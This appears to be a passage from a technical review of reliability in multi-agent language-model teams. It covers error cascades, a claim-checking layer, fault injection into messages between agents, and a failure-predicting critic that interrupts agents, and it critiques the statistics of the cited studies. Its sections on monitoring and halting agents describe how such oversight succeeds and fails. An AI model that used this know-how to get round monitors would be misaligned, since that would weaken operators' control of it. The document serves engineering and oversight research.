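Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as other work comes to depend on them. They intervened at three points and counted the rounds the error had already contaminated. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

The count stops at the correction, so a later correction will almost always have a higher count. It measures how much work somebody would have to recheck, which is useful for planning a halt. To find out whether agents resisted the correction or went back to the error afterwards, the researchers would also have to count contaminated rounds after each correction.

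*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, offers some evidence on whether early errors do more harm than later ones. Barrak examined errors that arose naturally as three agents answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question with that answer in view, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

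The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5 per cent for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions. Barrak concludes that most failures start with the planner. But the rule for assigning blame biases the results towards that conclusion. If all three agents are wrong, the failure counts as the planner's, even if the question was so hard that the other two would have failed without seeing the planner's answer.

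Reversing the order of the same three models is a better test. The chain answered 90.9 per cent of the AGIEval questions correctly with GPT-4o as planner and Gemini as critic, and 92.4 per cent with the roles swapped. The two orders tied on programming, and the order with the stronger planner scored 3.2 percentage points higher on logic questions. These differences are small compared with the gap between the planners' error rates, which was 33 percentage points on AGIEval.

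The later agents must therefore have corrected many mistakes. The reported repair rates, from 1 to 10 per cent, appear to be shares of all questions rather than of the wrong answers, which may be why they seem to fit the small fraction that Reid and colleagues mention. When GPT-4o was the planner on AGIEval, 213 of its 526 answers were wrong, but only about 84 of the final answers were. The executor and critic must have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors, or 61 per cent.

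The last agent can matter more than the first if the handoffs are poor. In a simpler version, each agent just passed its answer to the next. On programming questions, chains ending with Gemini scored 99 per cent, those ending with GPT-4o 72 or 73 per cent, and those ending with Claude 61 to 64 per cent, whichever models came before. Once Barrak gave the agents clear roles and a fixed format for handoffs, all eight chains scored between 89 and 99 per cent.

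Multiple-choice questions probably understate how much the first step matters, since a later agent can solve the question again. Reid and colleagues expect early errors to compound in long-term planning, where there is no correct answer to check a plan against. Barrak's results support checking the planner, but they do not justify leaving the final step unprotected.

### A layer that checks claims

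Xie and colleagues designed their intervention to leave the network's links unchanged, because operators often cannot alter which agents read each other's output. Removing links would lower *b*, but agents also use those links to correct one another. Niu and colleagues illustrate how much agents rely on links with an idealised team whose members take a majority vote and are each independently right 65 per cent of the time. An agent in this team needs to hear from 16 others to be right 90 per cent of the time. If each output goes to 16 recipients, checks must stop about 94 per cent of errors to bring *R* down to 1.

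The intervention is a layer that intercepts each message. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the message into separate claims, and an even smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. If the record supports a claim, the layer passes it on. If the record contradicts it, the layer returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence and a request for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer removes the contradicted claim and passes on the rest of the message.

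In practice, the record neither supports nor contradicts most claims. The layer has three settings for dealing with these uncertain claims:

- The cheapest setting passes them on with a warning label.
- The middle setting looks for evidence on claims from hubs, meaning agents that combine, summarise or decide, and labels the others.
- The strictest setting looks for evidence on every uncertain claim and labels those it cannot resolve.

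The researchers tested the layer on one framework for each topology, using census data analysis, mathematics problems and secondary-school science questions. They planted both plain and credible-sounding claims, with 1,080 runs for each setting. The next table shows the percentage of runs whose final result did not contain the error. The figures for each framework are averages of the published results for each task and wording.

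| | Agents check their own messages | Label uncertain claims | Check uncertain claims from hubs | Check all uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 35.6 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| AutoGen (everyone to everyone) | 36.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| LangGraph (hub) | 25.0 | 76.4 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| All three | 32.3 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Tokens per task | 13,212 | 20,789 | 30,947 | 56,314 |
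| Seconds per task | 101 | 150 | 179 | 215 |

The abstract reports an improvement from 32 per cent to at least 89 per cent. The 32 per cent is for agents that check their own messages, not for unprotected teams. In a separate comparison, unprotected teams avoided the error in 2 per cent of runs, used 7,365 tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 41 seconds per task.

Checking only hubs was almost as effective as checking everything and used 45 per cent fewer tokens. The difference in success, 1.4 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. Moving from labels to hub checks uses about 300,000 extra tokens for each additional run that avoids the error. Moving from hub checks to checking everything uses about 1.8 million, if it helps at all. Checking only hubs is therefore the better choice in most cases, although the researchers did not compare the settings with equal numbers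 of tokens.

Some individual results reverse these averages by a wide margin. For one wording of the planted claim on LangGraph's science questions, checking everything succeeded in 45 per cent of runs and labelling in 82.5 per cent. For another wording on the census tasks, checking everything succeeded in 97.5 per cent and labelling in only 20 per cent.

Xie and colleagues attribute the variation to how each framework coordinates its agents. Another possible cause is that the layer sometimes confirms a false claim. Later repetitions of the claim would then pass automatically, and the layer would block any agent that tried to correct it. In a separate test of the comparison step, GPT-4o-mini, which helps to judge the evidence, wrongly accepted 20.5 per cent of unsupported claims, compared with 2.3 per cent for the smaller model that normally does that step.

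Blocking was the essential part of the intervention. When the researchers removed it but kept the checks, teams avoided the error in 3 per cent of runs, about the same as with no protection. Teams avoided it in 14 per cent of runs without the checks, and in 40 per cent without splitting messages into claims. The cheapest setting therefore probably succeeds because it blocks contradicted claims, and the warning labels may contribute little.

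Xie and colleagues also compared the claim-checking layer with AGrail, which replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, and with a method that restricts which agent may act next. Both alternatives kept the error out of most runs, but most of those runs did not complete the task, so error rates alone would make the alternatives look much better than they were. Depending on the type of task, AGrail kept the error out of 75 to 83 per cent of runs, but only 5 to 21 per cent both avoided the error and completed the task. For the other method, the figures were 71 to 79 per cent and 7 to 26 per cent. With the three settings of the claim-checking layer, 83 to 99 per cent of runs did both.

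However, the layer had access to a knowledge base that the researchers had built, while the alternatives had only the task's text and data source. An operator without a reliable knowledge base for the team's work will probably get weaker results.

### Whether the model predicted the effect

Xie and colleagues switched the layer on, recorded the spread and fitted their model again, rather than using the model to forecast what the layer would do. The next table gives the values for two of the frameworks. The margin is *b*(1 − *h*) − *δ*, and a positive margin means that errors grow at first.

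| Framework and setting | 1 − *h* | *δ* | Margin | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, no layer | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 80% |
| LangGraph, labels only | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 18% |
| LangGraph, all claims checked | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4% |
| AutoGen, no layer | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 76% |
| AutoGen, labels only | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 17% |
| AutoGen, all claims checked | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 8% |

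The layer greatly reduced both the chance that a claim gets through and the final coverage. But every margin is still above zero, so by the model's criterion the teams remain in the failure regime. The number of adopters would initially double every 5 to 10 rounds with the layer, compared with less than one and a half rounds without it. On this reading, the layer slows the error enough for a short task to finish before the error spreads widely, but a team that worked for days might still lose control of the error.

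The data are too sparse to establish that either. The designers expected the layer to raise the recovery rate by prompting corrections, yet the fitted rate fell to zero in both frameworks. When few agents adopt a claim, there are few chances to observe one recovering, so the fitted rate may be zero only because the logs contained too little information. In AutoGen, a recovery rate of just over 0.15 would make the margin negative.

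Averaging across runs also hides whether the layer makes cascades smaller or less frequent. A final coverage of 18 per cent could mean that the error usually reached a small part of the team, or that it reached everyone in 18 per cent of runs and nobody in the rest.

The fitted values imply that labelling, together with blocking contradicted claims, stops 83 per cent of the claims that would otherwise get through in LangGraph and 81 per cent in AutoGen. A straightforward test of the model's ability to predict would be to measure that share on individual messages, put it into the model and forecast the coverage in a framework not used for fitting. Researchers could then run the team for 50 rounds instead of a handful, to see whether the error dies out or only spreads more slowly.

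## Teams of language-model agents: lost and damaged messages

The false claims that Xie and colleagues planted reached their recipients exactly as written. But messages between agents can disappear, arrive late or lose part of their content, particularly when the agents run on different machines and use remote tools. An agent that receives half a report may treat it as complete, so a delivery fault can start a cascade even if every agent has done its own work correctly.

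### Breaking one thing at a time

Lost and damaged messages are too rare and irregular for researchers to wait for, so they use fault injection. They repeat a run with one thing deliberately broken and everything else the same, then compare the outcome with that of the normal run. Engineers were testing computers this way by 1990, and Netflix later applied the idea to its live services under the name chaos engineering.

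In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fault injection to study small agent teams across more than 29,000 runs. Their program intercepts a message after the sender writes it and before the recipient reads it, then deletes, delays or alters it. The researchers check that the fault reached the recipient and trace its consequences through the team's later actions to the final result. In normal runs, messages pass through the same program unchanged, so any side effects of the interception occur in both kinds of run.

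These runs are less closely matched than those in the planner example, which shared random numbers. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran every combination of task, team and fault three times and compared success rates over many runs.

### The teams and the faults

The 100 tasks came from five domains: a shopping website, a website's administration pages, a discussion forum like Reddit, software repair, and office work at a simulated company. The researchers used three model configurations, built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, and arranged the agents in three topologies:

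- In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat topology has the same chain plus a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent, which bypasses the verifier.
- In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, and does the verifying and deciding itself.

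Faults could occur in three kinds of message: action requests, which carry instructions to the worker or a tool; observations, which return results from a tool or website; and evidence handoffs, which pass the worker's findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision.

The main experiment included six kinds of fault. One was a lost action request. The other five affected the evidence handoff: the message was lost, late, outdated, altered or incomplete. The researchers scheduled 16,200 faults, of which 15,882 took effect. Of the runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in task failure and 89.4 per cent had a consequence that the researchers could trace downstream, such as a step that the team could not complete or a decision made on incomplete evidence. Of the runs with such a consequence, 1,457 still succeeded.

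The failure rate is high partly because these teams had no routine for resending lost messages. Ordinary network software hides many faults from agents. In a separate test, the researchers introduced network faults, such as dropped packets and broken connections, into 3,600 runs, and 36 per cent of those runs showed none of the tracked symptoms. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept altered content. The altered messages in the main experiment therefore resemble errors introduced by the software that stores and assembles messages more than network faults.

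### One damaged message

In one run on the forum tasks, for example, a damaged message went unnoticed. The worker gathered its evidence correctly and sent it to the verifier. The injected fault removed three required items from the message but left the format valid, so the software could still read it. The verifier should have rejected the incomplete evidence but accepted it. No agent asked for the missing items, and the run continued normally until the final evaluation marked it as failed.

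The team's answer was still correct. The run failed because, for tasks like this one, Zhou and colleagues require the expected evidence to support the answer. The rule is reasonable for an operator who needs to audit decisions, since an answer without evidence may be right only by luck. But some of the recorded failures would have passed a test that checked only the answer. The effect is probably largest for messages with missing content, because the missing content may be the required evidence.

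### Failures without a signal

A failure is silent if the run continues without any immediate rejection or error. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 were silent, or 20.7 per cent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with part of its content missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered content | 26.3% |
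| Outdated evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost action request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

Messages with missing content caused about 70 per cent of all silent failures. Software can detect a lost message with a timer, but a readable, incomplete message does not cause it to stop. About a third of all failures lacked complete records, so the overall rate of 20.7 per cent is less certain than the differences between faults.

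*AgentCheck* (2026), which describes software that alters the responses agents receive from their tools, found a similar contrast. Five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but only about half of those in which the tool returned poor data.

Logs may not help much in diagnosing a fault after a run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether language models could identify an injected fault from the record of a run. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, picked the correct fault type from ten options only 24.8 per cent of the time. An operator who wants to stop silent failures should therefore check each message's content when it arrives rather than rely on finding the fault later.

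### A second route to the evidence

Teams with the flat topology succeeded much more often under faults than teams with the other two. The last column of the next table includes only runs whose matching normal run succeeded, so it leaves out tasks the team would probably have failed anyway.

| Topology | Success under faults | Otherwise successful runs lost to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 53.0% | 36.8–61.6%, depending on the model |
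| Sequential | 3.3% | 96.5–97.2% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% | 96.5–97.2% |

The flat topology's advantage comes from the direct link between the worker and the deciding agent. When the handoff of evidence to the verifier was lost, a second copy still reached the deciding agent. With this fault, switching from the sequential to the flat topology made 584 failed runs succeed and caused no new failures, which raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the handoff's content was altered, the gain was 42.3 points.

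The topologies' success rates differed by less than one percentage point when the faults were in action requests or observations. These faults occur before the worker has produced its evidence, so both routes depend on the same missing information.

How much the second route helps overall depends on where faults occur. In the main experiment, five of the six faults affected the evidence handoff, where the second route helps most, and the gain over the sequential topology was about 50 points. In a second experiment, only two of the five faults occurred there, and the average gain was about 22 points. The design also protected the second route completely, because the worker sent its direct copy before the program altered the other one.

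A team can sometimes replace missing information by looking it up again. On the administration tasks, agents worked in a loop and often requested several pages of data. The next table gives the success rates of teams using DeepSeek when a message disappeared, counting only tasks that the team completed without a fault.

| Topology | Lost action request | Lost observation | Lost evidence handoff |
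|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In the sequential and hierarchical teams, 82 of the 110 runs with a lost observation later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The team had finished browsing by the time of the evidence handoff and did not look anything up again. On the forum, software and office tasks, agents never looked again after a lost request or observation, and no run recovered.

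A second route is less reliable against damaged messages than against lost ones, because the deciding agent can use the other copy if one is lost but may have to work out which version is right if one is damaged. In the flat topology, missing content still caused every software-repair run to fail, while altered content caused only 3.1 per cent to fail. On the shopping tasks, altered content caused more failures than missing content, at 99.6 per cent of runs compared with 53 per cent. An operator would therefore need to test the kind of fault that matters for the task.

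Among matched runs with complete detection records, the overall failure rate was 94.6 per cent with the sequential topology and 32.1 per cent with the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 per cent of runs. An operator who added a second route and then watched only for error messages would therefore see a large improvement but miss about half of the remaining failures.

The extra link has another drawback, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. It increases *b*, the number of recipients of the worker's output, and bypasses the verifier, so while it protects against lost evidence, it can also carry the worker's own mistakes directly to the deciding agent. Having another agent check the evidence sent over this link might make it safer, but would require more computation.

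Records of naturally occurring failures support the general link between a team's topology and the kind of failure that occurs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, examined 851 records of agent teams and found that agents in one-way pipelines were particularly prone to withholding or ignoring information. The teams also used different software frameworks, which could explain part of the difference, but the pattern was similar in a smaller set of runs that used one framework for every topology.

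### Changing the model instead

An operator could also respond to faults by choosing a better model. Zhou and colleagues compared this with changing the topology, using 1,408 combinations of task, fault and repetition that had results for all three models and all three topologies. Switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The two changes rescued almost entirely different runs.

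This result is unsurprising for lost messages, because no model can use evidence it never receives. A more capable model might be better at noticing that evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The study included only three models, with different providers and server settings, so it cannot show how much a far stronger model would help. Model choice did matter once a second route was available, with results in the flat topology ranging from 36.8 to 61.6 per cent across models.

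A more capable model can make a team more vulnerable to errors. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, told the checking agent in one team to trust another agent's work unconditionally, then inserted errors into that work. With GPT-5, the team completed 6.3 per cent of the tasks it had solved when no errors were inserted. With DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model on normal tasks, it completed 70.6 per cent, because the checking agent often ignored the instruction and challenged the errors.

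### Retries and evidence checks

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. The first, execution protection, resends messages that fail to arrive and discards duplicates, because resending an order that had already arrived could lead the team to buy something twice. The second, evidence protection, checks whether a message contains the information the task requires and refers to the right item. If a message fails either check, the team fetches the information again.

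Without protection, 106 of the faulty runs failed. Execution protection rescued 67.9 per cent of them and evidence protection rescued the rest, with no overlap:

| Fault | Success without protection | With the relevant protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | 100% (execution) |
| Duplicate message | 0% | 100% (execution) |
| Part of the content missing | 55.6% | 100% (evidence) |
| Evidence about the wrong item | 50.0% | 100% (evidence) |

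Runs with outdated evidence already succeeded every time, so neither protection could improve them. With both protections active, the success rate was 100 per cent for all five faults. The counts work out to about 36 runs per fault, so having no failures for any one fault is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8 per cent. The split of 68 to 32 per cent depends on which faults the researchers chose, so it does not show which protection an operator needs more.

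On the forum tasks, evidence protection raised the success rate from 44.4 to 77.8 per cent when content was missing and from 33.3 to 77.8 per cent when content was altered. Normal runs had the same success rate, so the protection removed the effect of the fault but not the team's other causes of failure.

Evidence protection can be useful even when it does not change the final success rate. In one test of the flat topology, every faulty run succeeded without protection, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Because of the second route, the mistake did not show in the final result. With protection, agents no longer accepted the incorrect evidence, which would matter if another team later reused their intermediate work.

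Both protections depend on getting an undamaged copy of the message from some source. The researchers tested this by damaging first one delivery, then the repeated deliveries as well, and finally every route. The next table gives the number of successful runs out of 18 without protection and with both protections.

| What the fault damages | Sequential, without | Sequential, with both | Flat, without | Flat, with both |
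|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and repeated deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the fault affects every route, resending a message only produces another damaged copy. The evidence check can reject each copy but cannot supply the missing information. Copying a corrupted file to three places gives no protection for the same reason. Rereading the original source does protect against the fault, provided that the new reading travels by a route that still works.

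The researchers also compared fetching evidence again only after a failed check with fetching it again every time. On normal runs, the selective method made two fewer network requests (15.4 per cent fewer in the sequential topology and 13.3 per cent fewer in the flat one), with the same number of model calls and no drop in the success rate. The comparison did not include a system without protection, so it does not measure the selective method's full overhead.

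### From injected faults to real ones

All these success rates apply only to runs in which a fault has occurred. The researchers chose how often to inject each fault, so the results do not measure how often a deployed team would fail. If a similar mix of faults struck one run in 1,000, a sequential team would lose almost one run in 1,000 to them, and a flat team about one in 2,000. Whether a second route would be worth adding depends on the value of the runs it would save and on the true fault rate, which an operator would have to measure.

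The teams were also about as small as those in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and the study did not estimate *R*. In a network of hundreds of agents, one damaged report might reach many recipients, and resending messages after an outage could overload the agents that process them.

Faults that occur together are a more serious gap because they can remove the advantage of a second route. Suppose two routes each lose one message in 100. If the losses are independent, both routes fail on one message in 10,000. If half the losses on each route come from outages of a shared server, both fail on about one in 200. The repeated-fault test shows what happens in such cases but not how common they are.

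Tests with AgentChaos, a tool that introduces faults into the replies agents receive from their language models, suggest that combined faults can be much worse. For MapCoder, a team that writes programs in a fixed sequence of steps, the average fault reduced the success rate on one programming test by about 49 percentage points, and the worst combined fault reduced it by 86 points. When every model reply was faulty, even teams that had coped well with occasional faults did badly.

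### Other tools for fault injection

AgentChaos works between the agents and the company that hosts the model, so it needs no changes to the agents. It can replace a model's reply with an error, a timeout or nothing. It can also cut the reply off after 30 per cent of its length, garble its characters or change its format. The fault can occur once, on the first three calls, at random or on every call.

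In the figures on the project's website, MapCoder was the most fragile of four teams with all four models tested, but the order of the other three varied. EvoMAC, for example, lost the fewest points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. The website nevertheless says that the teams ranked in the same order of robustness with every model, and concludes that architecture determines robustness. The results support avoiding a fixed pipeline more strongly than they support any ranking of the alternatives.

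MAS-FIRE can inject 15 kinds of fault into a team of agents, including corrupted instructions, rewritten outputs and misdirected messages. Jia and colleagues found that duplicated, looping and misdirected messages did little harm to the team framework MetaGPT, which still completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks it could normally solve. MetaGPT filters such messages automatically, which may explain why it did better than the unprotected teams that failed whenever a message arrived twice.

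They also found that a team with a critique-and-revision loop withstood faulty plans much better than MetaGPT, whose agents work in a fixed sequence. But the first team answered questions about tables and MetaGPT wrote code, so the difference may be partly due to the tasks. Comparing topologies on the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) injected timeouts, usage limits, incomplete responses, changed data formats and outdated data into the tool calls of single agents. Gupta concludes that usage limits did the most harm, with a success rate of 93.75 per cent compared with 98.75 per cent for timeouts. With 80 runs for each fault, the difference is only four runs, which could easily be due to chance. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models.

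The tool llmmas-otel can delay, delete or shorten messages between agents, and can also disrupt calls to tools and models. It records normal and faulty runs in the same format, so researchers can compare them step by step. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) used it to delay one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds.

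They interpret the difference as a small delay growing as it passes through the team. Random variation in the length of runs is another plausible explanation, since a one-second pause does not change any message's content. They do not report comparing two sets of normal runs, which would show how much variation to expect.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a tool that makes this kind of control easier. The tool intercepts calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and can replace characters or words, change data types or disrupt timing. It can also intercept every call without changing anything, which serves the same purpose as the placebo test in the planner example. A fixed seed determines the schedule of faults, so researchers can repeat it, although the model's replies may still differ.

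## Stopping an agent when a monitor predicts failure

Retries and evidence checks respond to a fault that has already occurred. An operator might prefer to step in earlier, when an agent seems to be heading for failure. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, calls for automated monitoring of this kind because an agent's actions can do harm as soon as it takes them. But even an accurate monitor helps only if interrupting the agent makes success more likely.

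### An accurate critic and worse results

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a critic that estimates at each step how likely an agent is to fail its task. When the estimate exceeded 60 per cent, the software intervened, up to three times per task. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or kept the action and added a warning (append). The standard warning asked the agent to reconsider but did not say what was wrong. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence, making four versions.

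The critic was trained on 7,636 steps, each labelled by whether the task eventually succeeded. On 1,372 steps from tasks not used in training, it scored a step from a failed run higher than one from a successful run about 94 per cent of the time. These test steps came from only 21 tasks, so the figure is less certain than it would be if each step came from a different task.

The agents used three models on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 research and tool-use tasks) and ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks). The critic was not trained on ALFWorld. The next table gives the average success rate over three sets of runs, with the lowest and highest set in brackets. It shows only the best of the four versions in each case, which makes the interventions look better than they are.

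| Model and benchmark | Success without intervention, % | Success with the best version, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA | 57.0 (55–58) | 54.7 (54–56) | −2.3 |
| GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA | 70.3 (66–74) | 70.3 (69–72) | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA | 64.0 (61–69) | 38.0 (35–40) | −26.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B on GAIA | 18.9 (16.7–20.0) | 14.5 (10.0–16.7) | −4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 on GAIA | 34.4 (23.3–43.3) | 31.1 (23.3–36.7) | −3.3 |
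| MiniMax-M2.1 on GAIA | 46.7 (43.3–50.0) | 16.7 (13.3–20.0) | −30.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld | 5.8 (5.4–5.9) | 8.6 (7.4–10.4) | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld | 14.7 (13.9–16.3) | 15.8 (14.9–16.3) | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 on ALFWorld | 16.1 (15.3–16.8) | 16.6 (15.3–17.8) | +0.5 |

The two large losses are much larger than the variation between sets of runs. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance, especially on GAIA, where one task changes a set's score by 3.3 points.

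In one task, Qwen had to find when a variety show that *Live Wire Radio* might replace was created. Without intervention, it immediately gave the correct answer, 1974. With the critic active, the software intervened three times, and the agent dropped its answer, searched at length and settled on 2004. In this set of 100 HotPotQA runs, 11 tasks succeeded only without intervention and 7 succeeded only with it.

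Some of those 18 tasks would probably have changed anyway, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. This variation should produce as many apparent rescues as losses, so the net loss of four tasks measures the damage better than the 11 losses do. The net loss is still weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

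In the same runs, the critic appears to have been much less accurate than in testing. The software intervened three times, the maximum, in 78 of the 100 tasks, but only 42 had failed without it. At least 36 tasks that the agent could solve were therefore interrupted three times. One reason may be that a critic can raise a false alarm at every step. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of steps, it will interrupt about 23 per cent of sound five-step runs. Interruptions may also cause further alarms by diverting the agent from a good approach.

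### The break-even rule

Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is then

net gain = *f r* − (1 − *f*)*d*,

which is positive only if *f* is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose that *r* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1. If 20 per cent of runs fail, intervention rescues 6 runs in 100 and spoils 8, a loss of 2 points. If 60 per cent fail, it rescues 18 and spoils 4, a gain of 14 points. The break-even failure rate is 25 per cent.

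Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect critic would improve success on HotPotQA by triggering corrected rollback only in runs that would otherwise fail. The gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Each gain is the share of runs that rollback rescues, so subtracting the actual change in success from it gives the share that rollback spoils. The next table shows the resulting rates.

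| Agent on HotPotQA | Failure rate, *f* | Failures rescued, *r* | Successes spoiled, *d* | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

All three agents failed too rarely for intervention to pay. (The paper also has a table of pooled counts, but that table implies almost no net change for MiniMax, so it cannot describe the same runs.)

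The agents differed mainly in how they responded to interruption. Without the correction for overconfidence, the software intervened 2.5 times per task with GLM and 2.8 times with MiniMax. With rollback, GLM lost nothing on average and MiniMax lost 26 points. MiniMax often ran out of its 15 permitted steps, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3 to 46 per cent, so a larger step limit might have prevented much of the damage. MiniMax's success rate fell from 37 to 25 per cent when the software replaced the standard warning with specific advice written by the agent's own model.

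Better timing helped only slightly. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded in 51 per cent of runs with the critic and 49 per cent when the software interrupted just as often at random. Intervening only after the fifth step gave 53 per cent, still below the 57 per cent without intervention. All the harm that the researchers traced occurred in tasks the agent would otherwise have solved by its first or second step, so they recommend never intervening that early. But a delay can reduce *r* as well as *d*: on ALFWorld, where intervention had been useful, intervening only late removed the benefit.

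The perfect critic's gains of 4 to 8 points are the limit for this kind of rollback. An intervention that rescued more failures, such as passing the task to a stronger model, would have a higher limit. The researchers suggest letting the agent finish two runs and choosing the better one, which would gain 7 to 11 points if the choice were always correct. They have not yet found a reliable way to choose. When one of the two runs was right, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

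### Testing the intervention on fifty tasks

Because agents respond so differently, Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot before deployment. The operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention, estimates *f*, *r* and *d*, and intervenes only if *f* exceeds the break-even rate by a safe margin.

The pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks gave an *f* of 89 per cent and a break-even rate of 82 per cent, so the rule favoured intervention. Rollback also helped in the full evaluation, but it gained only 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the version, compared with 4.7 in the pilot.

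The pilot was too small to do much better. Its published rates match 50 tasks run three times, with 16 successes and 134 failures before intervention. Intervention rescued 16 of the failures and spoiled 9 of the successes, so the estimate of *d* rests on only the 16 runs that had succeeded. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 almost a quarter of the time. The best result in the full evaluation, a gain of 2.8 points, has a reported *p*-value of 0.014. If that value is not already corrected for the choice among four versions, a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.056.

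The researchers consider the pilot most valuable as a warning against intervening, but the only pilot they report supported intervening. On HotPotQA with MiniMax, a 50-task pilot would probably have given a clear warning, with about 15 tasks spoiled by intervening and 2 rescued. With Qwen, the expected numbers are 5 and 4, which are too close for a pilot of that size to have given a clear warning.

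Once an operator has measured *f*, *r* and *d* in a set of runs, the formula must reproduce the change in those runs exactly, so its agreement with the main results is not evidence that it can predict. It makes a prediction only when the rates come from other runs, and those rates may not hold for the runs being predicted. Qwen's *d*, for example, was 18 per cent on HotPotQA and 56 per cent in the ALFWorld pilot, so the researchers advise against using rates from one kind of task for another.

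### From one agent to a network

All these experiments used single agents taking successive steps, so a run that went wrong affected only one task. In a network, rescuing a run also prevents later errors, and spoiling one can start a cascade.

Suppose that *R* is 0.9 and that 5 outputs in 1,000 contain a first error. Each first error leads to 10 errors on average, or 50 per 1,000 outputs. If a monitor on every member corrects 30 per cent of faulty outputs, *R* falls to 0.63 and the average cascade to 2.7 errors. But if the monitor also introduces errors into 2 per cent of correct outputs, first errors rise from 5 to about 23 per 1,000, and total errors rise from 50 to 63 per 1,000, even though the network is further from the failure regime.

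In this example, the monitor does more good than harm only if it spoils less than about 1.5 per cent of sound outputs. If errors did not spread, each rescue would save only one output, and the limit would be 0.15 per cent. Someone who applies the single-agent rule to a network could therefore reject a monitor that would help. The example assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching first errors and later ones, which may be false if the errors that spread are mostly subtle.

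The kind of damage also matters, because recipients can notice a missing answer more easily than a wrong one, just as they can notice a lost message more easily than an altered one. Before applying the break-even rule to a network, an operator would have to measure how often intervention produces missing answers and how often it produces wrong ones, then simulate how recipients respond to each.

### When the halt depends on a person

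In these experiments, the software acted whenever the critic raised an alarm. Many real alarms go to a person, who may not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

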